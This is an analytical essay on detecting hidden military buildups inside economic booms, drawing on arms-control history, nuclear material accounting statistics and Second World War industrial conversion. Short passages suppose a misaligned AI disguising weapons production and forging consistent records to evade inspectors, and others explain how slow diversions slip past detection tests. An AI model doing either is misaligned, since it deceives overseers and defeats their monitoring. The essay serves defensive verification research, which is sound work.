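In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers. Each side could still build as many space rockets as it liked, but it would have to declare the factories, announce its production plans, explain what every rocket was for and let observers see each one before launch. These rules were meant to stop either side from stockpiling rockets and later converting them into missiles. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials also worried that inspectors might learn about American warheads, and they privately concluded that opening such factories would not be in the national interest.

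Around 1970 the problem of telling missiles from space rockets largely went away. The United States and the Soviet Union had begun to put missiles in hardened silos, and later on mobile launchers. Missiles tended to use solid fuel and could launch at short notice in most weather. Space rockets got bigger, kept using liquid fuel and spent days on well-known pads surrounded by support equipment. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell the two apart. In the arms talks of the 1970s the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

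Satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that changes in the rockets removed the dual-use problem. This seems right, since American analysts already knew where the main launch sites were in 1962 but still couldn't tell which rockets were weapons.

The change was a side effect of protecting missiles from attack. A missile that stands in the open for days is an easy target, so armed forces paid for silos that no satellite company would want. In general, a defender can expect to see a difference where a military system needs something that commercial buyers wouldn't pay for. But neither superpower was trying to disguise its missiles as space rockets. A builder that wanted to do so could leave its missiles on open launch pads and accept the risk, especially if it planned to strike first and didn't need them to survive an attack.

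The difference between space rockets and missiles may be shrinking. Mobile launchers and solid fuel used to point to a missile, but Iran launched a satellite from a mobile launcher in 2020 and tested a solid-fuelled satellite rocket in 2022. Turning a space rocket into an intercontinental missile would still take considerable modification.

### Warships that nobody had to inspect

The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited each great naval power's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. They also restricted the size and design of smaller ships. Neither treaty provided for inspectors, and each government relied on its own intelligence.

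The naval treaties could work without inspections because warships were easy to recognise. They had large guns, heavy armour and powerful engines, and yards built them over long periods, often in plain sight. Inspections would also have been unwelcome, because shipyards held secrets about many military and commercial vessels that the treaties didn't cover.

Navies could disguise warships as merchant ships, but rarely did. In both world wars, some used Q-ships, armed vessels posing as merchant ships to lure submarines to the surface. In the Second World War, some tankers and grain ships carried aircraft while flying civilian flags. Making a warship look like a merchant ship required substantial modifications and left it less effective in combat.

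The naval treaties give some reason to think ships can be monitored, but little reason to think the capacity to build them can be. A foreign agent could report correctly that a yard was building an ocean liner without knowing how soon it could switch to destroyers. China's commercial shipyards are hard to assess today for the same reason. The signatories also competed within the rules, and the Washington treaty set off a race to build heavy cruisers of the maximum permitted size.

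### How drones entered the dead zone

Drones were once easy to classify, because hardly anyone except armed forces used them. In 1987 a group of states agreed to restrict exports of missiles and drones that could carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They relied on their own intelligence to check compliance.

Vaynman and Volpe say military and civilian drones became harder to tell apart from 2006, when the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its first commercial drone licence. Competition for civilian customers made small drones cheaper and more reliable, and armed forces could use the same advances. Civilian and military models began to look alike and do similar work, such as patrolling, tracking and carrying loads. With a few modifications, the same drone could help after a disaster or drop munitions. The most advanced military drones were still distinctive but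 made up a shrinking share of the market.

Military and civilian drones therefore became harder to tell apart just as drones were spreading through farming, construction and logistics. A new limit on armed drones would have required inspections of civilian factories, exposing both commercial designs and wartime production capacity. States considered new limits but agreed on none, and by 2012 the old export rules covered only 7% of drone systems. The dataset ends in 2020, before the Russia–Ukraine war provided a much harder test of converting commercial drones to military use.

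Drones, spacecraft (after 1970) and biotechnology (after 1953) are the three technologies that moved into the dead zone, and civilian use of all three was growing. Rockets and rifles became easier to distinguish as their military versions grew more specialised. A boom in general-purpose robots looks more like the first group. Three cases are too few to establish a law, but they suggest that commercial growth can remove the differences observers relied on, as well as surround a military technology with similar-looking activity.

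### Factories are outside the dataset

Vaynman and Volpe's dataset covers finished weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They deliberately left out the means of production, which the argument about a boom is mostly about. In an appendix, they give quick scores to some of the technologies they excluded, and rate industrial manufacturing, 3D printing, semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Those ratings would put all four in the dead zone.

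These scores only weakly support the claim that threatening and legitimate capacity use the same plants and machines, because they are not backed by case studies. The absence of treaties on factories also does not show that monitoring factories is impossible. Vaynman and Volpe point out that states never seriously considered such treaties because they had little to gain from mutual restraint. Vaynman and Volpe excluded these technologies partly because including them would have made the theory look better supported than it is.

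The closest thing to a test came after the First World War, when the Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production in Germany. Allied inspectors had to separate general machinery from machines made especially for war, such as lathes for gun barrels, in a country with about 7,000 factories. Many machines could do both kinds of work. According to the historian Richard Shuster, whom Vaynman and Volpe cite, the firm Rheinmetall produced artillery under the guise of railway development. The Allies left much of Germany's stock of machine tools intact, so inspectors had to keep making surprise visits to check that factories hadn't secretly switched to making arms.

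Germany was a defeated country that could hardly refuse inspections, yet inspectors still couldn't tell military from civilian use just by looking at the machines and had to watch how people used them. Surprise visits were a reasonable solution in one country with a fairly stable set of factories, but they would be much harder to keep up in an economy adding thousands of plants a year.

3D printing would make it even harder to tell what a plant produces from its machines. A printer builds an object in layers from a digital file, so a plant can switch products without the new moulds or special tools that would otherwise give an inspector a clue. The design can also be emailed across a border, which leaves customs officers no part to intercept.

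But industrial metal printers may keep better records than older machines did. Some suppliers already fit the printers with sensors that report how customers use them. If suppliers and inspectors could trust those records, they might be able to follow what a plant made from day to day. An inspector at a plant that prints reactor fuel might find a file for a plutonium sphere, which would reveal more than anything about the building. Metal printing could also have little effect on nuclear weapons, since countries have long been able to make parts for basic enrichment centrifuges in simple machine shops.

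AI could extend the problem from factories to the machines they make. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the theory to foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The more general a model is, the easier it is to move from civilian to military work. For example, a model that helps doctors with diagnosis could be adapted for battlefield triage. Hickey considers computing power the most promising place to look for signs of a military purpose, and data and algorithms poor ones. If such models ran general-purpose robots, a defender might no longer learn anything useful from how the robots were developed or converted to military use. The defender would then have to judge by the robots' appearance and location, and their owner could change the location overnight.

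### Better monitoring can make agreement harder

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warned that better sensors and AI analysis don't always solve the problem, because the same tools can help a state spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, develops the point for an imagined agreement in which the United States and China would declare and monitor very large AI training runs.

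Computing is a good test because today's boom in data centres already offers decent cover for a buildup. Data centres are also fairly easy to see, and could keep logs of how their owners use the chips. But the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might need to know how many chips there were, how busy they were and what data passed between them. The monitor could use the same information to work out how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks were.

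Daley describes a loop in which fear of espionage leads the inspected country to restrict access, leaving doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of espionage. AI speeds this up because better analysis can extract secrets from data that looked harmless when the country handed it over, perhaps years earlier.

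Part of the dispute is political, since better instruments can't settle how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that would have required inspections.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. A monitoring system should show whether a country is complying while revealing as little else as possible, and the country should be able to verify what the system collected. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unrelated information in a few narrow tasks, but Daley accepts that nobody has shown this approach would work against a determined state.

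The loop applies only to monitoring that needs the other side's consent. A defender that uses its own satellites or buys trade data benefits more straightforwardly from better analysis. Daley also assumes that both countries want warning of the other's actions. A country that expected its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to agree to monitoring, and the leading state in an industrial explosion might expect this.

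### Builders that aren't states

The theory is about treaties between governments, and it only partly applies to other builders. Much of the disclosure problem comes from revealing secrets to a foreign rival. If the builder is a small group inside a company, the defender may be the company's own government, which can order an audit and keep the results confidential. Police could therefore inspect a robot factory that would be in the dead zone for foreign inspectors. The audit could still expose trade secrets, but the military risk would be much smaller.

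That helps less against a misaligned AI system. Domestic inspectors could get into the plant, but they would still have to recognise what they were looking at. Vaynman and Volpe treat distinguishability mainly as a feature of a technology at a particular time. An AI in charge of design could deliberately make military production hard to distinguish from civilian production, choosing general-purpose machines over better specialised ones and leaving the military software until last. This would reduce performance, as it did when navies disguised warships. The host government might also protect the AI unintentionally by turning foreign inspectors away to guard its own secrets.

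For technologies in the dead zone, including AI, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states may do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities. Governments would watch for forbidden actions instead of trying to classify every machine. They acknowledge that a response could begin only after someone has broken the rule. That may be tolerable when converting a factory takes a year and the first forbidden step is visible, but if conversion takes only a software update, the first forbidden act could be the attack itself.

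## The statistics of spotting a diversion in a growing economy

When inspectors can get into a plant, they can compare what went in with what came out and look for a shortfall. Nuclear inspectors have done this for decades at plants that handle plutonium, and their record is good evidence of how well accounting can expose a diversion from a large, legitimate flow. They mainly worry about a state taking material from its own civilian plants, but the same accounts can help a government catch employees who steal it.

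### Material unaccounted for

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks the books of such plants with a simple balance:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

MUF stands for *material unaccounted for*, the difference between the stock a plant should have according to its records and the stock its operator measures. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 3,000 kg, ships 2,900 kg and measures 590 kg at the end, its MUF is 10 kg.

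Where material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero. With liquids and powders, the IAEA expects some discrepancy even when everyone is honest. Powder sticks in the cracks of machines, some plutonium leaves with the waste, and every instrument is slightly off. The typical error in a material balance is 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25% in a waste store.

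These errors grow roughly in proportion to the amount of material, but a bomb needs the same amount of plutonium however big the plant is. The IAEA uses a working figure of 8 kg and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month.

Someone diverting plutonium may not have to forge any records. In what the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), the diverter removes material and relies on measurement error to explain the shortfall. According to the IAEA's glossary, inspectors are unlikely to detect this at a plant with a very large throughput. An operator can also make the shortfall look smaller by overstating how much plutonium left as waste.

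*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) documents that large discrepancies have been common. By 1994, a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai had about 69 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF). Its operator blamed powder stuck inside the equipment, but could measure that powder only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, so inspectors couldn't rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and took more than two years after the discrepancy became public to bring the MUF below 10 kg. In 2005, Britain's Sellafield site reported a MUF of 29.6 kg. The UK Atomic Energy Authority said this was "within international standards" (Los Angeles Times, *Plant Can’t Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*). That was probably correct, but meeting those standards doesn't show that no plutonium was taken.

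### The smallest diversion a defender can rely on detecting

Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured discrepancy when nothing is missing, and assume the errors are normally distributed. The defender raises an alarm when the discrepancy exceeds a threshold c. To limit the risk of a false alarm to α, the defender sets c = z₁₋α·σ, where z₁₋α is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α.

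Now suppose someone has taken an amount D (a quantity here, where earlier it was a delay). The discrepancy then varies around D instead of zero. To keep the risk of missing the diversion down to β, D must lie z₁₋β·σ above the threshold. Adding the two distances gives the smallest diversion the defender can reliably detect:

D = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)·σ, with σ = εT

Here T is the throughput, and ε is the error as a share of it. If both risks are 5%, each z is 1.645, so D = 3.29εT. With a 1% error, D is about 3.3% of throughput.

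At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which would process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year at full capacity, this comes to 246 kg of plutonium, enough for more than 30 bombs. Lyman takes that figure from a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of MIT. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) gives the operator's more modest plans for the first years. The table applies the same 1% error to those plans and to a small German plant at Karlsruhe that closed in 1990.

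| Plant | Plutonium separated | Smallest reliably detectable loss | Bombs' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe, per year | 300 kg | 10 kg | 1.2 |
| Rokkasho, first half-year | 600 kg | 20 kg | 2.5 |
| Rokkasho, planned for 2030 | 3,200 kg | 105 kg | 13 |
| Rokkasho, full capacity | about 7,500 kg | 246 kg | 31 |

The Rokkasho rows are still hypothetical because the plant is unfinished. *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that its completion date has moved back 27 times and that the local governor expects another delay.

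The same arithmetic applies to robots. If a defender knows output to within 1%, it can reliably detect the diversion of as few as about 33,000 robots from an output of one million a year. At twelve million a year, the rate that AI 2027 imagines for the end of 2028, the minimum rises to about 395,000, which is the same share of output. The defender could therefore reliably detect the diversion of a 100,000-robot army only while output stayed below about three million a year. Starting from the 600,000 industrial robots that companies installed in 2025, output would reach that level in a little over two years if it doubled annually, but in about 24 years if it grew by 7% a year.

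This comparison understates how accurately a defender could count robots. Robots are separate items with serial numbers, so an inspectorate with full access could bring the error close to zero, as it does with nuclear fuel assemblies. Without such access, the error could easily be 5%, and a diversion of 160,000 robots out of a million might go unnoticed. The error depends more on how complete the reporting is than on how hard robots are to count.

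The defender also can't improve its chances just by lowering the threshold. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, warn that frequent false alarms disrupt production and may lead operators to ignore the detection system or switch it off. But cutting the false-alarm risk from 5% to 1% raises D from 3.3% of output to 4.0%. The IAEA's outside advisers recommended at least a 90–95% chance of detection with less than a 5% risk of a false alarm. The agency acknowledged that it couldn't meet that standard for a single bomb's worth of plutonium, and for a time it used a weaker goal based on what its instruments could detect.

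### Errors that average out and errors that don't

More frequent measurement helps if the errors are random. Suppose a defender estimates robot output every month, and each estimate has an independent random error of 1%. The monthly errors partly cancel, so the error in the annual total is 1%/√12, or about 0.3%. The smallest reliably detectable diversion falls from 33,000 robots in a million to about 9,500.

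Systematic error stays the same from one measurement to the next. If a survey overlooks the same group of small suppliers every month, twelve surveys are no better than one, and the threshold stays at 33,000.

The defender can correct systematic error by calibrating its measurements against something it knows accurately. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that studies of old records from the Tokai reprocessing plant found biases specific to each type of reactor that had supplied the fuel. An economic inspectorate could similarly check its survey for bias by counting every machine in a random sample of factories and comparing the counts with the survey.

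A constant bias does little harm if the defender only wants to spot a change, since a series that is always 5% too low still gives the right growth rate. But a boom makes a constant bias unlikely, because surveys tend to be slow to pick up new firms, and the share of output from new firms would change from year to year.

A steady diversion can also look exactly like a measurement bias. *On the effect of systematic errors in near real time accountancy* analyses tests that compare each new discrepancy with the one predicted from earlier discrepancies. If the systematic error varies at least as much as the random error and the inspector doesn't know by how much, the average wait for an alarm tends towards infinity. Even when the inspector does know, the alarm comes no sooner with a constant loss than with no loss, because the test's predictions adjust to include the loss. According to Ehinger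 and Johnson, a major problem at Tokai was that the operator lacked reliable estimates of its own errors.

Balancing the books more often also means less material passes through the plant in each period. At full capacity, about 145 kg of plutonium would pass through Rokkasho in a week, and 3.3% of that is less than 5 kg, so weekly balances could in principle reveal the sudden loss of a bomb's worth. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so inspectors have to estimate the material still in the pipes instead. Someone who takes a little each week could also escape detection.

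### Statistics that arrive late

A reprocessing plant at least has a design capacity that inspectors know in advance. The baseline for a booming economy keeps moving, and by the time statisticians publish a figure it describes an economy that no longer exists. If capacity doubles every T₂ years and the figures are L years old, they understate current capacity by

1 − 2^(−L/T₂)

With a six-month lag and a one-year doubling time, they miss 29% of what exists.

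| Doubling time | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 8 years | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 2 years | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| 1 year | 16% | 29% | 50% |
| 6 months | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The top two rows roughly match the recent growth rates of the US economy and of the world's stock of industrial robots, so a half-year delay is only a minor problem today. In an economy that doubled every year, the same delay would hide far more than a 1% measurement error does.

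The defender could correct for the delay if it knew the growth rate. If capacity doubled steadily every year, the defender would multiply a six-month-old figure by 1.41. But it also learns about growth late. If the true doubling time could be anything from 9 to 15 months, current capacity could be anywhere from 1.32 to 1.59 times the old figure. The top of that range is 20% above the bottom, and a buildup could account for all of the difference.

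Later revisions to the data are more useful for explaining a buildup afterwards than for defending against it. An accurate account of last year's robot production would show where an army came from, but it might arrive after the army had attacked.

### Change-point tests and slow ramps

A defender who watches a series month by month doesn't have to judge each figure by itself. Change-point tests look for the moment at which a series starts to behave differently. A standard one is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which keeps a running score:

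S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is how far the month's figure lies above the baseline, in standard deviations. The allowance k stops ordinary fluctuations from adding up, and the test raises an alarm when the score passes a limit h. With the textbook settings k = 0.5 and h = 5, a monthly excess of one standard deviation, too small to stand out in any single month, raises the score by about half a point a month and triggers an alarm after roughly ten months.

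Burr and Hamada (2013), in *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, compare tests of this kind with a single test of the year's cumulative MUF. They also examine what happens when inspectors have to estimate the errors from limited data, as they normally would in an economy.

CUSUM depends on having a baseline. Suppose a defender tracks the share of robots that go missing between factories and declared buyers, and that this share normally varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The share also drifts without any diversion as factories and customers change, so the defender resets the baseline each month to the average of the previous twelve. A builder then diverts 0.1% of output in the first month, 0.2% in the second, and so on. The baseline lags by about six and a half months, so the diversion raises the share above it by at most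 0.65 points on average, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because this is well below the allowance, an alarm would probably take more than a decade. If factories made one million robots a year, the builder would have about 150,000 after five years.

A defender who had kept the original baseline would probably have gotten an alarm within three years. But in a fast-changing economy, a fixed baseline would also set off alarms about honest firms. The defender has to choose between updating the baseline, which makes the diversion look normal, and keeping one that soon goes out of date.

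Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem called *concept drift*, in which the relationship between the data and what they indicate changes over time. A model that learned to recognise suspicious factories in 2026 might fail in 2028 because ordinary factories look different by then. One remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, and another is to monitor its error rate and retrain the model when that rate rises.

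Tracking a model's errors works well for a spam filter because users keep marking messages as spam. A defender might not confirm a single buildup in decades, so it couldn't tell how many it was missing. It could, however, inspect a random sample of plants every year and update the baseline only from those it confirmed were innocent. It could also keep the old model running alongside the new one. If the new model classified every month as normal while the old one fit the data worse and worse, analysts could look for the reason before retiring the old one.

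### When almost every alarm is false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when threatening plants are rare. Suppose a boom adds 10,000 plants, 5 of which are part of a buildup, and a test detects 95% of threatening plants but wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones.

| | Threatening | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4.75 | 499.75 | 504.5 |
| No alarm | 0.25 | 9,495.25 | 9,495.5 |
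| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

About 1% of the alarms are true (4.75 of about 505). For half to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%.

Such a test is still useful, because it narrows the search from 10,000 plants to about 500 and raises the odds that any one of them is threatening about nineteenfold. If the five threatening plants belong to a single programme, finding one may be enough to expose the rest. But inspectors would have to visit all 500, which would take twenty teams almost a year if each team inspected one plant a fortnight. If the number of new plants doubled the following year, the same twenty teams would have about 1,000 alarms to check.

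Further tests help a lot if their errors are independent. A second test with the same error rates would leave about 30 suspects, 15% of them threatening, and a third would leave five or six, more than three-quarters of them threatening. But an innocent plant that looks odd in one way often looks odd in others. A remote, automated plant with its own power station and few staff might fail tests of electricity data, hiring data and satellite images. The second and third tests would then remove far fewer false alarms.

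Even when inspectors take an alarm seriously, it may take a long time to resolve. At Tokai, inspectors wanted the operator to cut open its equipment, the operator balked, and the dispute stayed unresolved until an outside group publicised it. This happened in a cooperative country. Lyman quotes the team that designed Rokkasho's inspection system as saying that "open and full cooperation" was the most important factor in the system's success, and a state with something to hide wouldn't provide that.

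### Cross-checking inputs, outputs and sales

The tests so far have mostly favoured the builder, because each looks at one series and growth makes that series unpredictable. The defender can do much better by comparing several series from the same period.

Suppose a company made 500,000 robots last year and reports making one million this year, in line with an industry that is doubling. It actually built 1,060,000 and sent 60,000 to a hidden warehouse. A defender who can forecast output only to within 10% can't reliably detect an excess below about 330,000 robots. The company's motor purchases have also risen slightly faster than expected, but that wouldn't look odd in a boom.

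But the motors are enough for 1,060,000 robots, and customers received only one million. If each count has an independent error of 1%, the error in the difference is √2%, or about 1.4%, and the defender can reliably detect a gap of about 47,000 robots. The growth rate no longer matters, because both counts describe the same year.

The IAEA already matches every shipment of nuclear material that one site or country reports against the receipt that another reports. This kind of check gave the first warning of a leak at Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield. According to Lyman, a broken pipe released liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium over some eight months. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning and raised no alarm. In March 2005 the plant's safeguards staff noticed that the amount of material received didn't match the amount that customers had shipped. This was a limited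 success, because the leaked plutonium was enough for more than 20 bombs and nobody was trying to hide the leak. In 2001 the operator and European inspectors had described the plant's near-real-time accounting as fully operational.

Cross-checks make a diversion harder to hide than a single account does, because the builder has to falsify several records consistently. At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied readings from paper chart recorders on 25 tanks. The readings came from the operator's own equipment, but Ehinger and Johnson note that falsifying so many charts consistently by hand would have taken great effort. A misaligned AI system that ran a plant could generate consistent false digital records with very little effort. The defender would then need records from people and machines outside the AI's control.

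Ordinary commerce provides some of these records because buyers and sellers want to know what is changing hands. In the early years of civilian reprocessing, electricity companies sent agents to a plant at West Valley, New York, to watch the measurements and sometimes analyse samples independently. The IAEA later modelled its inspections on this practice. A builder with outside suppliers and customers faces similar scrutiny, but one that makes its own motors, chips and steel, as the robot zones in AI 2027 increasingly could, leaves far fewer outside records to compare.

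Combining different kinds of data can also help detect a diversion sooner. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) simulates an enrichment plant that normally supplies low-enriched uranium to several customers. The algorithm learns the usual pattern across several kinds of observation and raises an alarm when new observations depart from it by a statistically significant amount. The results come from simulations, and the method needs a period of normal operation to learn from, which a booming economy might not offer.

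The weak point of any cross-check is the conversion rate between inputs and outputs. If a new design used two fewer motors per robot and the defender didn't know, it would underestimate how many robots the motors could make and miss the extra ones. If it assumed the saving before factories had switched to the new design, it would overestimate the number and suspect a diversion that hadn't happened. A builder could also hide diverted parts by overstating its scrap rate, just as a nuclear operator can overstate its waste. A defender who relied on the detailed American input-output tables would be using conversion rates that are nine years old.

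Cross-checks within the declared economy also miss a plant that takes nothing from it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the IAEA's older system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Other sources exposed the weapons programmes, or the states abandoned them, before they produced a weapon. Governments then gave inspectors broader powers to look for undeclared sites, and Baker knows of no major failure where those powers apply. A secret factory complex that could overpower a country would need far more machines and electricity than a small enrichment hall, so it would be harder to cut off from the rest of the economy.

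### Better statistics on AI's productive capacity

Economists have begun to propose statistics that would give a faster and more accurate baseline, at least for computing. The newsletter Import AI describes a 2026 paper, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, which the Peterson Institute for International Economics published. Its authors include Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the survey of growth models mentioned earlier. They estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion of output in 2025, too little to move GDP much, but that its capacity was growing extraordinarily fast. They measure that capacity in three ways:

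| Measure | Growth | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025 | 9 months |
| Computing capacity | more than 200% a year | under 8 months |
| AI output adjusted for quality | 2,271% in 2025 | under 3 months |

The measures diverge because newer chips do more for the same money and better algorithms do more with the same chips. Revenue rises much more slowly than any measure of capability because the price of a given level of capability falls almost as fast as output grows. At these growth rates, figures six months old would miss more than 40% of computing capacity and almost 80% of quality-adjusted output.

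One objection is that GDP should count cheap things at their low prices. If a task that cost $100 now costs $1, the economy hasn't gained $99 of output each time someone repeats it. The quality-adjusted figure also depends heavily on the benchmarks that define quality. This objection has some force for estimates of living standards, but a defender cares about what a stock of machines could do, whatever its market price. If the price of robots halved each year while the number sold doubled, spending on robots would stay flat even as enough of them accumulated to form an army.

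Korinek and his co-authors propose that statistical agencies publish *satellite accounts*, separate tables that measure one part of the economy in more detail than GDP does, with figures such as spending on computing. Agencies, companies and universities would jointly collect better primary data, including how much computing is used to train models and how much to run them. Governments would then use measures of AI's capacity in their medium-term economic projections.

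The paper is mainly about jobs and tax revenue, not hidden military buildups, and a defender couldn't learn from national totals what any particular data centre was for. But the totals would still reduce both the error and the delay in the baseline. The primary data could be especially useful if agencies collected physical counts as well as dollar figures. AI chips can be counted, and relatively few companies make the most advanced ones. An agency could compare the number of chips shipped by manufacturers with the numbers held by data centres, according to their reports, and scrapped by owners. It would then have the same kind of balance that the IAEA uses for plutonium, and could start looking for any chips that were unaccounted for.

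## How fast civilian factories have turned to weapons

The argument that a boom could hide a dangerous buildup assumes that a builder can turn diverted resources into weapons quickly compared with the time a defender needs to respond. If conversion took years, missing a diversion would matter less. The Second World War is the best test of this assumption, because whole industries switched to making arms and left detailed records. The evidence is about states, though, and mostly about the United States, which rearmed openly.

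### From the order to full production

Factories start converting when they receive orders, and placing those orders can itself be slow. Before the Second World War, American planners surveyed about 20,000 plants and earmarked roughly half of them for particular munitions, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces. The plans were of little use by 1940 because they assumed a much smaller programme. That summer Congress lowered the limit on profits from aircraft contracts from 12% to 8% of cost, and manufacturers refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress had provided money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33.

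The builder then has to settle the design. A factory can't make specialised tools for a plane that keeps changing, but armed forces learn from combat and keep asking for changes. *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the same history, describes the compromise. Factories mass-produced a few basic models, and separate modification centres added armour, guns or radios afterwards. These centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak.

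Shortages of machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, often delayed production. About 61% of the money spent on the Army's aircraft plants went to machinery and equipment, and 35% to buildings. A bomber plant in Omaha should have had all its machine tools by January 1942 but had only half. A month later, officials told trade journalists that industry would have to convert with practically no new machine tools of the scarcest kinds, according to the transcript in the War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942).

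Factories therefore had to retool with the equipment they had, which meant rearranging machines, making new dies and working to finer tolerances. *Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942) reports that making a connecting rod, which links a piston to the crankshaft, took 25 operations for a Cadillac car engine but 93 for an Allison aircraft engine.

Workers also needed retraining. Skilled welders from car-body factories took three to six weeks to qualify for work on stainless steel. Workers left so often that in 1942 aircraft manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people to add 1,000 to their workforce. Experienced managers were even scarcer, because the five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later.

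The date of a factory's first finished weapon is a poor guide to when it will reach full production. Car companies made their first tanks largely in their tool rooms while they were still rearranging their main plants. New aircraft assembly plants took 18 months on average to produce an acceptable plane, and another 13 to reach full operation. Much of those 13 months went on learning. At Consolidated's plant in San Diego, a B-24 heavy bomber took 24,800 hours of labour in January 1943 and 14,500 a year later.

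### Willow Run

Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run, in Michigan, is the most famous example of a car company making weapons. In late 1940 the Army wanted more B-24s than Consolidated, the plane's designer, could build. Ford agreed to make 100 sets of parts a month for other companies to assemble. During 1941 the government raised the target to 150 sets of parts and 200 complete bombers a month.

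Builders broke ground on Ford's bomber plant on 18 April 1941, according to the USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. Workers finished the first part that December, two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the first bomber flew on 15 May 1942, Business Insider reports. Ford began delivering complete bombers in September 1942, but averaged only about 82 a month up to the end of 1943. That September, Army officials were so worried about the delays that they suggested the government take over management.

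Output at Willow Run peaked at 428 bombers in August 1944, according to the official history. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, from The Henry Ford museum in Michigan, gives a higher figure for an earlier month: 453 planes in April 1944, or about one an hour. Measured by airframe weight, the factory's best month equalled half the best month of the entire German aircraft industry.

Ford's Willow Run plant took 40 months to go from groundbreaking to its official production peak, though the first bomber flew after only 13. Getting the assembly line to work sooner would therefore have saved more time than building the plant faster. Ford had modeled the line on a car plant, which suited a product that rarely changed. The B-24 changed constantly, according to The Henry Ford's *B-24 Bombers on Assembly Line at Ford Motor Company Willow Run*. Despite its resources, Ford got into production later than most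 other airframe manufacturers.

### When a car plant really became a tank plant

Willow Run was a new factory on a new site. The government paid for it, and Ford supplied the managers and methods. It had never made cars, so it doesn't fit the narrower definition of conversion used by Donald Nelson, who chaired the War Production Board. He meant making war goods on machines that had been making something else.

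By Nelson's definition, the car industry did little conversion before 1942. Packard made aircraft engines in a disused plant, while Ford, Buick and Studebaker built new plants. No car company wanted to give up its customers unless its competitors did the same. Chrysler agreed in mid-1940 to run a new tank factory that the government would build near Detroit. Michiganology's *Arsenal of Democracy* dates the first tank to April 1941 and the 2,000th to a year later.

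Conversion in the strict sense began in earnest when the US government stopped car production in early 1942. Carmakers had said that only 10–15% of their machine tools could make munitions, but by June 1942 about 66% of the tools were doing war work. In 1941, more than half of the industry's munitions had been military trucks and other motor vehicles and parts, which took little or no conversion to make.

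Cadillac delivered its first light tank 55 days after it stopped making cars, according to the New Cadillac Database. But the preparation had started months earlier. According to Weapons and Warfare, Cadillac had suggested fitting an existing light tank with two of its car engines and its automatic transmission. The Army tested a converted tank in the autumn of 1941, and Cadillac had an order for 75 by November. Cadillac also already knew how to make much of the tank, including the engines and transmission.

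| Change | Time to first unit | Time to full production |
|---|---|---|
| Cadillac car plant to light tanks | 55 days after car production stopped | – |
| New Chrysler tank plant | about 10 months | – |
| Car-engine plant to aircraft engines | – | about 23 months |
| New aircraft-engine plant | – | 23 months |
| Aircraft plant to a different plane | – | 28 months |
| New aircraft assembly plant | 18 months | 31 months |

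Converting a car-engine plant to make aircraft engines took about as long as building a new aircraft-engine plant, because both needed special machinery that took as long to make as the building. Already having the right machines therefore helps a manufacturer much more than already having a building.

So conversion is quick for some products but not for others. A defender that needs 18 months to respond could do so in time for a new bomber factory, but not for a plant like Cadillac's if it noticed nothing until car production stopped. Cadillac's earlier steps were a trial vehicle, some drawings and a small order, all of which a government could plausibly keep secret. Before the war, the Army had wanted to give civilian firms similar small "educational orders" so that they would learn to make a weapon before anyone needed it in quantity.

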